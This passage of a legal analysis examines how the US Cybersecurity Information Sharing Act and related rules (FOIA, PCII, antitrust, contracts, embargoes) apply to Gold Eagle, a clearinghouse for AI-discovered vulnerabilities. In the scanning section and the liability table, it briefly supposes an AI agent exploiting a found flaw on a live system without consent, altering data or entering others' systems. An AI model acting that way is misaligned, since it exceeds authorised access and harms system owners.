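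The Act also makes an exception for a regulated company that tells its federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat. A bank could use it after an attack, but it offers little help with Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse is not the bank's regulator, and a dormant flaw may not count as a threat, which the Act defines as an action on or through a system.

The president could remove much of the doubt about Treasury by designating it to run an additional channel under Section 1504, after giving Congress at least 30 days' notice and an explanation. Treasury would be eligible, though Congress expressly excluded the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency. Neither K&L Gates nor Wiley Rein mentions any such designation for Gold Eagle.

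### Reports through a university platform

K&L Gates warned in July that companies should not assume that a report sent through VINCE, a platform then run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, counts as sharing with the federal government. The firm was also unsure whether such a report had to go through the designated federal process to gain the law's protections.

The Act defines a federal entity as a department or agency of the United States, or a component of one. Carnegie Mellon is none of these, even when it works under a federal contract. On that reading, a developer that reports a flaw to the institute is sharing with another private organisation. This would help the developer in a lawsuit, because private sharing does not have to go through the Homeland Security channel. It would help less with confidentiality, because the Act's exemption from public-records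 requests covers information shared with the government. The institute would make a separate disclosure when it passed the report to CISA, and would have to meet the channel condition itself.

A court could instead treat the institute as CISA's agent for receiving reports. The developer would then be sharing with the government, and its immunity would depend on whether VINCE was part of the Homeland Security process. Under the DHS and DOJ guidance, companies can share through that process by using other DHS programmes, which supports the developer. So the developer has a reasonable argument under either reading, although under this one it would need evidence of how CISA had set up the platform.

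Published accounts disagree about whether a report reaches VINCE or Gold Eagle first. The channel condition is probably easier to meet if the report first enters VINCE, CISA's disclosure platform, than if it first enters a separate system that Treasury controls.

K&L Gates's concern is somewhat weaker now that CISA has moved to VINCE-NT. A company that uses the new platform sends its report to a component of the Department of Homeland Security through a web form, which is close to what section 1504 describes. The concern still applies to reports sent to the institute's own VINCE and to any bulk feed that runs directly into Gold Eagle. A one-sentence confirmation from CISA that both VINCE-NT and Gold Eagle are part of the section 1504 process would resolve most of the concern. A developer that plans to submit findings in bulk should ask for that confirmation in writing.

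### Scanning systems and installing patches

Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists three activities with liability protection: sharing threat information, deploying defensive measures and monitoring networks. The alert adds that protection for applying defensive measures distributed by Gold Eagle will be important to participants. The immunity provision, Section 1505 of the U.S. Code, is narrower. It bars lawsuits over monitoring and over sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures, but does not mention operating a defensive measure, which is what a bank does when it installs a patch.

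Like Wiley Rein, the Congressional Research Service and A&O Shearman describe the protection broadly. The Research Service includes "implementing protective actions" among the activities that the Act protects from liability, and A&O Shearman refers to immunity for "providing defensive measures". A&O Shearman's phrase can be read to mean sharing such measures, which would be accurate. The Research Service's wording is harder to reconcile with section 1505.

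The omission seems deliberate, because section 1503 separately permits monitoring, operating defensive measures and sharing. DHS and DOJ added a note to their 2024 guidance stating that this permission applies even where the liability protection does not.

A company that installs a patch on its own system, or on another's with written consent, can therefore use the Act to defend itself against a claim that some other law prohibited the installation. The Act's permission is much less useful against a claim of carelessness. If a bank installed a patch without testing it and customers could not make payments for two days, they could claim that the bank had been careless, even though the installation was lawful. The Act would not require a court to dismiss that claim, although the bank could still use any defence available under ordinary law.

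The Act protects scanning better. It defines monitoring to include scanning information that is stored on, processed by or passing through a system. A company may monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and another organisation's systems with that organisation's authorisation and written consent. If an AI developer scans a bank's live network for flaws on those terms, section 1505 protects both the scanning and a qualifying report of the results. Because this protection depends on the bank's consent, an email recording it may be a very important legal document for the project.

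The developer should also keep its model within the scope of that consent. An AI agent that discovers a flaw may try to exploit it to prove it is real, and in doing so may change data or enter a connected system that belongs to someone else. This would be difficult to call monitoring, and the Act does not permit unauthorised access as a defensive measure.

### Cooperation between competitors

Gold Eagle brings together competing companies, including AI developers, security firms and banks. Antitrust law can treat an exchange of commercial information between competitors as a step towards collusion. Section 1503 of the U.S. Code therefore provides that private entities do not violate antitrust law when they exchange indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The exemption covers federal antitrust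 law and any state antitrust law consistent with it. It applies whether or not companies use the Homeland Security channel, so it can also cover industry projects such as Akrites and Athena.

Under section 1507 of the U.S. Code, the Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing a market between competitors, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. Two AI developers may share information about a flaw and write a patch together, but they may not agree on what to charge for scanning or use the same meetings to exchange the release dates of their next models. An agreement among participants to stop buying from a vendor that patches slowly could be a boycott, even if its purpose is to improve security.

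Coordinated scanning falls between these examples. If two competing developers each scan a different set of open-source libraries, both help to prevent attacks and neither gives up a paying customer. The exemption for assistance probably covers this, even though a scanning plan is not an indicator. It would be much riskier for the developers to divide up banks that buy commercial scanning services. Gold Eagle's administrators could reduce the risk by assigning targets themselves on published security grounds and keeping commercial staff out of the discussions.

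### An example: a flaw in a bank's software library

Suppose an AI developer's model examines a copy of an open-source library on the developer's own computers. The library opens documents that people upload to websites. The model finds that a specially made document would let an attacker run commands on the server, and writes a short proof of concept. A bank uses the library on the page where customers upload proof of income. The developer checks the finding, removes personal information and reports the finding through CISA's platform while the Act is in force. CISA contacts the maintainer, who writes a patch, and warns the bank, which installs the patch.

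| Possible lawsuit | Would the Act bar it? |
|---|---|
| The maintainer sues the developer because the report damaged the library's reputation | Yes, if the developer met the conditions |
| The bank sues the developer for disclosing that it uses the library | Only if that detail was necessary to describe the flaw |
| Customers sue the developer because the report contained their records | No, if the developer knew the records were personal and unrelated to a threat |
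| Customers sue the bank because it ignored the warning and thieves took their data | No |
| Customers sue the bank because the installed patch interrupted payments | No |
| The bank sues the maintainer over the original flaw | No |
| The bank sues the maintainer over a defective patch | Unclear |
| The owner of a live system sues the developer because its model tested the exploit there without consent | No |

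The developer has the strongest claim to protection. It shared a vulnerability for a protective purpose, probably through the right channel, and the maintainer's complaint is directly about that sharing. The case for sharing the bank's name is weaker. DHS and DOJ accept that a victim's identity can sometimes be an indicator, but nobody has attacked this bank, and the maintainer can fix the library without knowing who uses it. The developer should leave the name out of the report. If it had promised the bank confidentiality, naming the bank could also breach that agreement, because the Act leaves private contracts in place.

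The Act gives the bank less protection. Section 1505 protects its receipt of the warning and creates no duty to act on it, but the Act does not remove duties under other laws, such as a duty to take reasonable care of customers' data. If thieves stole that data, customers could sue over the bank's failure to patch, and the warning could help them show that the bank knew of the danger. A cautious bank may therefore hesitate to accept hundreds of alerts that it lacks the staff to handle. It would do better to accept them and record how it ranked them and why it postponed some repairs.

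The defective patch is the hardest case. A maintainer could argue that section 1505 bars the bank's lawsuit because the bank is suing over the sharing of a defensive measure. The bank would reply that it is suing over poor workmanship. Both descriptions are plausible, and the Act's wording does not settle which one applies. Open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility for defects, so a volunteer maintainer may have a better defence in the licence than in the Act. Whether section 1505 applies matters more for a company whose engineers write patches for Gold Eagle.

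Few of these lawsuits are likely, particularly against the developer, because a report about public code rarely harms anyone. Wiley Rein's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* warns mainly of claims over monitoring networks and handling personal information. It notes that plaintiffs often bring class actions under wiretapping laws over common online practices. As far as lawsuits are concerned, the White House official's warning therefore applies better to scanning live systems than to reporting flaws in open-source code. The loss of the Act's confidentiality provisions could still discourage those reports.

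### Repeated expiry and renewal

Congress set the original Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) listed the protections that lapsed with it, including those on liability, antitrust, public-records requests and regulatory use. As Covington's lawyers explained on Inside Privacy, companies could still legally exchange threat information but could no longer rely on the Act when they did.

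Congress restored the Act through short-term extensions, but it lapsed again before that year's appropriations law extended it to 30 September 2026. K&L Gates referred to "additional brief lapses" after the first, while Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported two in all.

Many of the legal notes on Gold Eagle still list the law's old September expiry date. At the start of that month, the House approved a temporary funding bill that the Senate had already passed. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that the bill moved the expiry to 11 December. The IT Nerd (2026), in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, quoted Doc McConnell, head of policy at the security firm Finite State, who welcomed the extension but called short-term renewals "counterproductive".

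A longer renewal has support from both parties. In 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill to extend the Act to 2035 with some changes. In the Senate, Democrat Gary Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills with the same end date, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked them. Paul wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that the amendment would make it illegal to send the FBI to Twitter or Facebook to threaten them.

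Paul's complaint is partly about the agency CISA and its past work on online disinformation. Peters has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act, which lawyers also call CISA. The amendment has little to do with software flaws, so improvements to Gold Eagle would not resolve the dispute. Trump administration officials have asked for a straightforward extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

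Industry groups are now trying to bypass the committee. Thirty-five of them wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services committees on 1 November, asking for a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. Business Roundtable led the letter, and the signatories included the Chamber of Commerce and groups from aviation, telecommunications and technology. They argued that AI can find and exploit vulnerabilities at machine speed, so defenders need the legal certainty to share information just as quickly. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives 2035 as the end date they want. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) notes that many infrastructure associations backed the request.

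The House version of the defence bill contains the ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. Starks noted that the bill often passes at the end of the year or early in the next, which could be after the Act expires. On 23 November Bureaucracy Times still gave 11 December as the expiry date, and no further extension appears to have passed by early December. The Act is therefore still in force but due to expire within days, though another temporary funding bill could extend it again.

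It is uncertain how much another lapse would reduce sharing. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might become less willing to share, and that the market for cybersecurity services to other companies "may collapse" without the Act's explicit permissions. Daniel's experience suggests a milder effect. More than a year after the original expiry, he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing, but thought that uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. The Cyber Threat Alliance's members already share information and have procedures for it, but Gold Eagle has to persuade newcomers, whom Daniel thought most likely to hold back.

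### Reports that straddle a lapse

Information that a company shares before the Act lapses stays protected afterwards. Section 1510 (U.S. Code, *Effective period*, as amended in 2026) continues the Act's provisions for any authorised action taken before the Act expires, and for information obtained through that action. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and A&O Shearman read it this way. If a developer submits a qualifying report on 10 December 2026 and someone sues over it two years later, the developer can still claim immunity.

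But vulnerability cases often last weeks or months and involve many messages. If the Act lapses on 11 December and the developer sends a new proof of concept a week later, that message is a new act of sharing and has no protection. Protection is less clear if CISA's contact at a vendor forwards the original report after the lapse. The vendor obtained the information while the Act was in force, which favors protection, but DHS and DOJ treat every transmission as a separate act of sharing. A developer with a finding ready in early December can reduce this risk by sending the technical description, the proof of concept and any proposed patch together before the deadline.

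Companies that shared information during the 2025 lapse may not be protected. One of Peters's bills would have made the protection retroactive, but it has not become law. These companies could still argue that the law covers the lapse, because Congress replaced only the end date when it amended section 1510 in 2026, and the section now describes a single unbroken period starting in December 2015. An opponent would answer that Congress does not normally take away an existing right to sue without saying so clearly. It would be unwise to share sensitive information during a future lapse in the hope that Congress will cover the gap later.

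### What a contract could replace

If the Act expired, the contractual protection that Wiley Rein suggested could give signatories considerable protection from one another. Participants could agree not to sue each other over reports made in good faith, to limit damages for a defective patch, and to keep shared findings confidential. A bank could give written permission for a scan and specify which systems the model may access. These terms would be useful even while the Act is in force, because they could cover installing patches and exchanging scanning plans.

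But people who did not sign the agreement would keep their right to sue, including customers whose data leaked and any maintainer who had never joined. Private parties cannot exempt themselves from antitrust law. The state laws that the Act overrides would also apply again to new monitoring and sharing. Participants could ask the government to pay any damages they owed to outsiders, but federal agencies generally cannot make open-ended promises of that kind without authority from Congress.

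A sensible agreement would therefore let some activities continue during a lapse and halt others. Participants could keep reporting flaws in public code, where the risk of a lawsuit is low, after checking how the government would keep the reports confidential. They could suspend scans of live networks that carry customers' communications, and stop discussions between competitors that depend on the antitrust exemption. The agreement should make the suspension automatic, because Congress has let the Act expire before and companies may have only a few days' notice.

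## Keeping submitted vulnerabilities confidential

Most of the details a maintainer needs to fix a flaw would also help an attacker exploit it, so the information Gold Eagle collects is dangerous if attackers obtain it, at least until operators have installed a patch. At the launch, SC Media noted that the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data. The government does not appear to have published handling rules for the clearinghouse since then, so a company has to work out from general laws how its submissions are protected.

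### What a submission can give away

Suppose a water utility has an AI model examine its control system, and the model finds a flaw in the controller that runs the pumps. The utility's report names the controller and explains how to attack it. An attached log shows network addresses and which office computers can reach the pumps. The report also quotes a few lines of the manufacturer's source code, which the manufacturer treats as a trade secret (information that is valuable because competitors don't have it). An engineer has also attached an email in which the utility's lawyer discusses whether customers could sue.

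The utility needs to keep this information secret for different lengths of time. The flaw loses most of its value to attackers once operators have patched it, though patching pumps may take years. The network layout stays sensitive for as long as the utility uses it. The source code stops being a trade secret as soon as it becomes public, and keeping the lawyer's email secret matters mainly if somebody sues.

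The utility can leave much of this out. CERT/CC asks reporters not to put sensitive information in the product field of its reporting form, because its system copies that text into acknowledgement emails. CERT/CC also shares reporters' contact details with vendors unless they object. The form has a box for private comments, which CERT/CC promises not to publish or pass to vendors, but that promise would not protect the comments from a court order or theft.

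### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. A competitor could ask for every report about a rival's product.

The 2015 Act blocks public-records requests for cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that a company shares with the federal government under its terms. Section 1504 of the U.S. Code requires agencies to withhold them "without discretion", so officials cannot choose to release them. The exemption also overrides state and local public-records laws, which residents could otherwise use to request a city-owned water utility's own copy.

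The exemption covers only material that meets the Act's definitions and conditions. The description of the pump flaw qualifies. The network log qualifies only if the flaw can't be described without it, and an email about who should pay for the repair doesn't qualify.

For the rest, a company would usually rely on FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Gold Eagle has published no such assurance. A short written assurance from CISA or the Treasury Department would strengthen a company's position. The company should also mark sensitive pages as proprietary, because agencies must generally notify a submitter before releasing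 commercial information marked this way.

If the 2015 Act expired, Exemption 4 would become the main protection for new reports. It would work reasonably well for a software company, but a volunteer who reported a flaw in a free library might struggle to show that the report was commercial information.

CISA's move to VINCE-NT in September has made the exemption more important. FOIA applies to federal agencies and generally not to private universities, although it can cover records that a contractor keeps for an agency. When Carnegie Mellon hosted the platform, a requester might have had to argue that the reports were government records, but reports on CISA's own platform clearly are.

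### Legal advice and trade secrets

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of court. A client who voluntarily shows one to an outsider usually waives the privilege, and an opponent can then demand the document. Similarly, the owner of a trade secret can lose protection for it by not taking reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Section 1504 removes this risk only for the indicators and defensive measures in a submission. A company that provides them to the federal government under the 2015 Act does not waive any privilege or legal protection, including trade secret protection. If a description of the pump flaw has to include a few lines of the manufacturer's code, disclosing them to CISA does not by itself end the code's trade secret status. The utility may still have breached a contract with the manufacturer, since the Act leaves private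 contracts in place.

The rule probably would not protect the lawyer's email, because an opinion about possible lawsuits does not describe a vulnerability and so is not an indicator. The engineer may also have waived the privilege by attaching the email.

The rule also covers only information sent to the federal government. K&L Gates advised companies to consider what happens to privilege when they send a report through a university's platform instead of directly to an agency. If a court treated Carnegie Mellon as a private recipient, the company could not rely on section 1504. The Act has no equivalent rule for sharing between private organisations, so the same problem arises when a utility sends a report to WaterISAC.

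Many technical reports were never privileged. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. The case for privilege is even weaker for a routine AI scan.

Steptoe recommends that companies decide in advance when to involve lawyers in assessing a vulnerability, and that they keep detailed records, including memos explaining why they accepted a risk. This advice is hard to combine because a memo explaining why a bank postponed a patch is the first thing an injured customer's lawyer would ask for, though it may also be the bank's best evidence that it acted sensibly. The bank should keep the memo factual, since a judge may read it, and put legal advice in a separate document. Gold Eagle rarely needs either the memo or the legal advice.

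### Subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or give testimony. The FOIA exemption does not block a subpoena, because FOIA governs only requests from the public. The 2015 Act also does not create a new privilege for submissions. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

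The exposure depends on who holds the document. Customers who sue a bank can demand its own copy of a report during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. They could demand the bank's internal scan results even if it had never contacted Gold Eagle, but a submission adds a clear, dated record of what the bank knew. The bank can ask the judge for a protective order, which might let only the lawyers and their experts see the technical details.

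Getting the document from the government is harder. Federal agencies have their own rules for subpoenas in lawsuits between private parties, and an employee may not hand over records without the agency's approval. State courts generally cannot force a federal agency to comply. A federal court can review a refusal, but a customer's lawyer would probably get the document faster from the bank.

As a private university, Carnegie Mellon has less protection. A court can cancel or narrow a subpoena that demands trade secrets or confidential commercial information, but the submitter has to know about the subpoena to object. Gold Eagle's terms should therefore require any custodian to notify the submitter promptly of any subpoena. The university will still have a role after the move to VINCE-NT, because inactive cases remain on the old system and some may concern flaws that nobody fixed.

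### The PCII program

An older federal scheme offers better protection in civil lawsuits. Congress created the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program in 2002 so that infrastructure companies could tell the government about weaknesses without making them public. CISA runs it. K&L Gates advised companies to evaluate it separately from the 2015 Act, and the procedure shows why:

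1. The company chooses information that relates to the security of critical infrastructure and is not customarily public. It must submit the information voluntarily, not because an agency has used a legal power to demand it.
2. It sends the information to the PCII office or an official whom the office has designated. It includes a written statement that it expects protection under the 2002 law, and a signed certification.
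3. The office treats the information as protected from the moment it arrives.
4. Staff validate the submission by checking that the information fits the legal definition and that the paperwork is complete. They do not test whether a reported flaw is real. If something is missing, they ask the company for it, and if the information does not qualify, they normally return or destroy it.
5. Staff mark validated information as PCII and give it an identification number. Only trained people who need it for their official work may see it.

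If the company made the protected submission in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. The information is exempt from FOIA and state public-records laws, and submitting it does not waive privilege. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The government may still use it in criminal cases and show it to Congress.

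PCII status covers the submission but not the facts in it. A customer's lawyer who learns of the flaw from another source may use that information. The company may also still have to disclose its own copy, so a bank might not be able to shield a scan report by sending it to CISA. In 2009, a California appeals court ruled that Santa Clara County could not refuse to release its digital map data merely because it had submitted the data to the PCII program. The court read the federal restrictions as binding those who receive PCII, not those who submit it.

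| | 2015 Act | PCII program |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | Non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure |
| How protection begins | Automatically, if the sharing meets the Act's conditions | On receipt with the required statement, subject to validation |
| FOIA | Exempt | Exempt |
| Privilege | Sharing with the federal government does not waive it | Submission does not waive it |
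| Use in civil lawsuits | No general ban | No direct use without consent |
| Immunity for the act of sharing | Yes, with conditions | No |
| Who may receive the details | Government, companies and others | Mainly authorised government users and contractors |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it | None |

The two schemes are not interchangeable, because Gold Eagle has to send details of a flaw to whoever can fix it, and a volunteer maintainer will rarely be an authorised PCII user. The government may issue public warnings based on PCII, but it must conceal the source and any proprietary information. Such a warning might be enough to tell utilities to install an update, but a maintainer needs more detail to write the update.

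The information may not qualify either. A flaw in a library that runs water pumps probably relates to critical infrastructure, but one in a photo-editing program probably does not. An AI developer with several thousand findings would have to sort them first, and validating each one could delay repairs.

PCII is better suited to background material. The water utility could report the flaw through VINCE-NT and separately send the PCII office its network diagram and a list of sites that cannot accept a patch. Published accounts of VINCE-NT mention no PCII option, and the utility should not assume that a report to one part of CISA is protected under a program run by another. It would need to follow the PCII procedure itself.

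### Who in the government can see a submission

The Homeland Security channel automatically shares reports with the Departments of Commerce, Energy, Justice, the Treasury and War, and with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A submitter who uses this channel therefore cannot keep a report within CISA.

The Act lets those bodies use the information only to protect systems, identify threats and vulnerabilities, respond to serious physical or economic dangers, protect children, and investigate certain crimes, including fraud and espionage. A separate clause limits how regulators may use it.

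The Department of War takes part in Gold Eagle through the National Security Agency, which both defends American systems and gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign ones. A developer might fear that the NSA would exploit a reported flaw before anyone patched it. The Act's list of permitted uses does not include foreign intelligence collection, so the developer has a good argument that the Act forbids such use. But the Act defines "cybersecurity purpose" broadly, and a government lawyer could argue that spying on foreign hackers helps to protect American systems. The developer would probably never learn that the NSA had used the flaw, and the Act gives it no right to sue if it did. A participation agreement could settle the question by prohibiting any offensive use of a submitted flaw.

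### A university institute as custodian

Until September, companies sent their reports to a platform at the Software Engineering Institute. K&L Gates thought the institute's status as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) made it suitable for holding sensitive data.

The long-standing text of section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, supports K&L Gates's summary on independence and conflicts of interest, but the summary is slightly too strong on competition. Under section 35.017, the government intends that an FFRDC not use its privileged access to compete with private companies. A related section requires the agreement with the sponsoring agency to prohibit the FFRDC from competing for most federal contracts.

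K&L Gates also suggested that the FFRDC form protects data from "public release". Section 35.017 itself contains no exemption from FOIA or subpoenas and no promise of secrecy to the companies whose data the institute holds. Such a promise would have to be in a contract, and the government has not published one for Gold Eagle.

The regulation gives a clear basis for the firm's doubt about Treasury's authority over an institute that the Department of War sponsors. To assign the institute work, Treasury needs to use the Economy Act, which lets one agency pay another for services, or another suitable law. CISA already has a route, since it partly funds CERT/CC's disclosure work through the institute's defence contract, according to a CERT/CC notice. Treasury could avoid much of the difficulty by leaving this work to CISA. The government's choice of route matters to submitters because it may determine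 which agency's confidentiality terms bind the institute's staff.

K&L Gates also doubted that submitters knew enough about what those staff could see. Under section 35.017, the institute has wide access, including to proprietary data. It needs that access for its work, but a submitter should ask whether analysts can open every case or only the ones assigned to them. The institute could answer without helping an attacker.

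The firm's last doubt concerned the institute's duty to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. "Affairs" most naturally means the institute's finances, management and other work, but the regulation does not exclude the contents of individual reports. The Department of War might therefore be able to see a report that a company meant only for CERT/CC. This changes little for reports that go through the Homeland Security channel, because the Department of War receives the indicators anyway. It matters more for reports that a company gives only to the institute, and for the old cases still stored there.

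### A breach of the government's systems

Legal protections do little to stop hackers. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that criminal gangs and hostile governments would probably try hard to break into the VINCE database. Moussouris told the publication that "increased centralization of unpatched vulnerabilities is a juicy target for adversaries", because one successful attack could replace more than a thousand separate ones. Moussouris's firm, Luta Security, wrote after the launch that the government and most private organisations still lacked basic processes for handling vulnerabilities.

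CVELogic's *cert vince CVE Vulnerabilities (6)* lists six published vulnerabilities in VINCE, which is not many for web software. One, from October 2024, exposed information about users to anyone who had logged in, and another let an administrator disrupt the service. The developers fixed both in later versions, and neither description mentions access to confidential reports. Still, the October 2024 flaw shows that an outsider with an ordinary account can be a risk, which matters on a platform that invites reporters, vendors and researchers to work together.

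Treasury itself had a break-in in November, at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. On 24 November it disclosed that someone had gained access to "a limited subset of its systems", according to Trapnell (2026), in *Treasury's financial crime unit hit by cyber intrusion*. FinCEN took some systems offline as a precaution and extended filing deadlines. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, reported that the FBI and CISA were involved in the investigation. Investigators had so far found no evidence that the intruder had reached the databases of bank reports or company ownership.

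Neither account connects the incident to Gold Eagle. The incident is relevant because FinCEN, like the clearinghouse, holds confidential information from private companies, and its parent department, Treasury, leads Gold Eagle. But the intruder apparently did not reach the main databases, so FinCEN may have separated its systems well enough to contain the damage. CISA's security also matters more than Treasury's for any report stored in VINCE-NT.

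CISA was also breached in January 2024, when hackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access software to enter a system that held chemical plants' security assessments. The agency found no evidence that the data had been copied, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have seen it.

The federal government's wider security record is worse than the FinCEN incident alone suggests. Greig noted that several Chinese state-backed groups had been accused of breaching Treasury in 2024 and 2025, and listed 2026 cyberattacks that caused outages or data breaches at the Departments of Defense, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture. The CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies reportedly lost unclassified information in breaches that became public on the same day as the FinCEN incident. The hackers behind the CIA breach allegedly used Artex, a platform that can direct any large language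 model through several stages of an attack. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that, a week later, leaders of four financial regulators assured House members that they were being "vigilant". A company that sends an unpatched flaw to Gold Eagle should plan for the possibility that someone will steal it.

Vulnerabilities could also leak while being distributed, and in July officials were still building the leak-resistant system for distributing them. The Record reported that the National Cyber Director described VINCE on the launch press call as the hub for secure sharing, so VINCE-NT may be part of the solution. Poireault reported that VINCE-NT has built-in tools for collaborating while protecting sensitive data. But CISA did not respond before publication to French's questions about VINCE-NT's security improvements, and neither Poireault's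 article nor French's describes VINCE-NT as the system promised in July. As of early December, the government does not appear to have announced that this system was finished.

Even on a secure platform, administrators cannot control what recipients do with a report after opening it. They could reduce the risk of leaks by giving full details only to the people writing the patch, and telling everyone else just which product is affected and how to protect it in the meantime. A developer submitting a report could also keep its working exploit on its own servers and send it directly to the maintainer, so that a thief who broke into the clearinghouse would find only a description. This precaution delays attackers less than it once did, because they can now write exploits so quickly with AI.

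## Contracts, embargoes and legal duties to disclose

Keeping a flaw secret hides it from attackers, but can also hide it from people who have a right to know. A software maker may have agreed with Gold Eagle not to disclose a flaw until a set date, while its contract with a hospital requires it to warn the hospital sooner. If attackers then use the flaw, the company may also have to report to regulators and investors.

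### Contracts that forbid or require disclosure

Companies often discover flaws while working under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep another party's information secret. Suppose a bank hires an AI developer to scan its payment system, part of which comes from an outside supplier. The developer's NDA with the bank probably covers the scan results, and the supplier's licence may forbid the bank to show the code or test results to anyone else. If the scan finds a flaw in the supplier's code, the developer needs the bank's permission to report it to Gold Eagle, and the bank may need the supplier's permission too.

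Most NDAs make an exception for disclosures that the law requires, but no law requires a report to Gold Eagle. A bank that volunteers a supplier's confidential information therefore can't rely on that exception, as it could if it handed over the same information under a subpoena.

Flaws in open-source code are easier to disclose. If the developer finds one while working inside the bank's system, the flaw is not the bank's secret, though the bank's use of the library may be. The developer could scan the public copy of the library on its own computers and report that result. It should still ask the bank first, because a broadly worded NDA may cover everything the developer learned on the job.

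The choice of platform, which K&L Gates raised in connection with privilege, can also affect whether a report breaches an NDA. If the NDA permits disclosure only to "government authorities", a report to CISA's VINCE-NT should be allowed, but one to Carnegie Mellon's platform may be a breach.

Some contracts also depend on the 2015 Act. In *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion*, Wiley Rein noted that vendor contracts and terms of service may include provisions on collecting and sharing cybersecurity information, and advised companies to review any that relied on the Act. A clause that permits sharing "as authorised by" the Act may no longer permit any sharing once the Act expires.

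Other contracts require disclosure, such as those in which hospitals and banks often make their software suppliers promise to notify them promptly of serious flaws. If a supplier learns of such a flaw through Gold Eagle and the programme forbids it to tell outsiders, the supplier has to break one of its promises.

### How the 2015 Act treats contracts

The Act's permission to share overrides other laws, but Section 1507 of the U.S. Code largely prevents it from overriding an NDA. Under that section, nothing in the Act may be read to "amend, repeal, or supersede any current or future contractual agreement". The rule also covers terms of service, and contracts between companies and federal agencies.

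Some doubt remains because section 1505 bars lawsuits "for the sharing or receipt" of an indicator. If the bank sued the AI developer for breaking its NDA, the developer could argue that the contract still exists but the court must dismiss the suit. The bank would reply that making a contract unenforceable amounts to superseding it. The bank has the better argument, since section 1507 deals specifically with contracts and applies to the whole Act, including the immunity, so the developer should assume that its NDA binds it.

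The same rule would make an embargo in a Gold Eagle participation agreement enforceable, because the agreement would be a contract that the Act preserves. Without an agreement, the government could still attach a restriction to a warning, since the Act requires recipients to obey lawful limits on sharing. But the Act does not give one contract priority over another, so a supplier may owe the hospital damages if it keeps the embargo, or lose its access to Gold Eagle if it warns the hospital.

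Better drafting can prevent much of this. An NDA could allow either party to report a flaw to the software's maker, to CISA and to named coordinators, without identifying the customer. A notice clause could let the supplier delay notice during an embargo, up to a fixed limit, as long as it immediately tells the customer how to reduce the risk. An AI developer can add such terms to its standard contract fairly easily, but a supplier with thousands of negotiated contracts will probably have to wait until each comes up for renewal.

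### How long an embargo lasts

Gold Eagle has no published embargo rule. The nearest guide is CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which covers cases CERT/CC coordinates through VINCE. CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It tells affected vendors its plans beforehand and negotiates other dates when necessary.

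CERT/CC is inconsistent about when the 45 days start. In its policy it counts from the initial report, but in its advice to vendors it counts from its first attempt to contact them. The two dates could be weeks apart if reports wait in a queue, as Moussouris expects they will.

The length of the embargo is a compromise. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and thinks a shorter one would not realistically help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix, because researchers who see no prospect of publication often feel they must publish on their own to pressure the vendor. AI strengthens the case for a short embargo, since another team's model may find the same flaw at any time, but it also gives maintainers more flaws to fix in those 45 days.

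Even under an embargo, CERT/CC generally shares details of a vulnerability before publication with trusted people outside the case who can contribute to the solution. These include vendors, community experts, its sponsors and critical infrastructure sites that it believes to be at risk. CERT/CC decides who receives this early warning.

This timetable only partly resolves Mayer Brown's question about how long findings will stay inside Gold Eagle. According to K&L Gates, Gold Eagle sends only selected reports to VINCE. A finding that never becomes a case has no known publication date, and CERT/CC does not promise to publish every flaw it handles. CISA, which now runs its cases on VINCE-NT, does not appear to have announced whether the 45-day target applies there.

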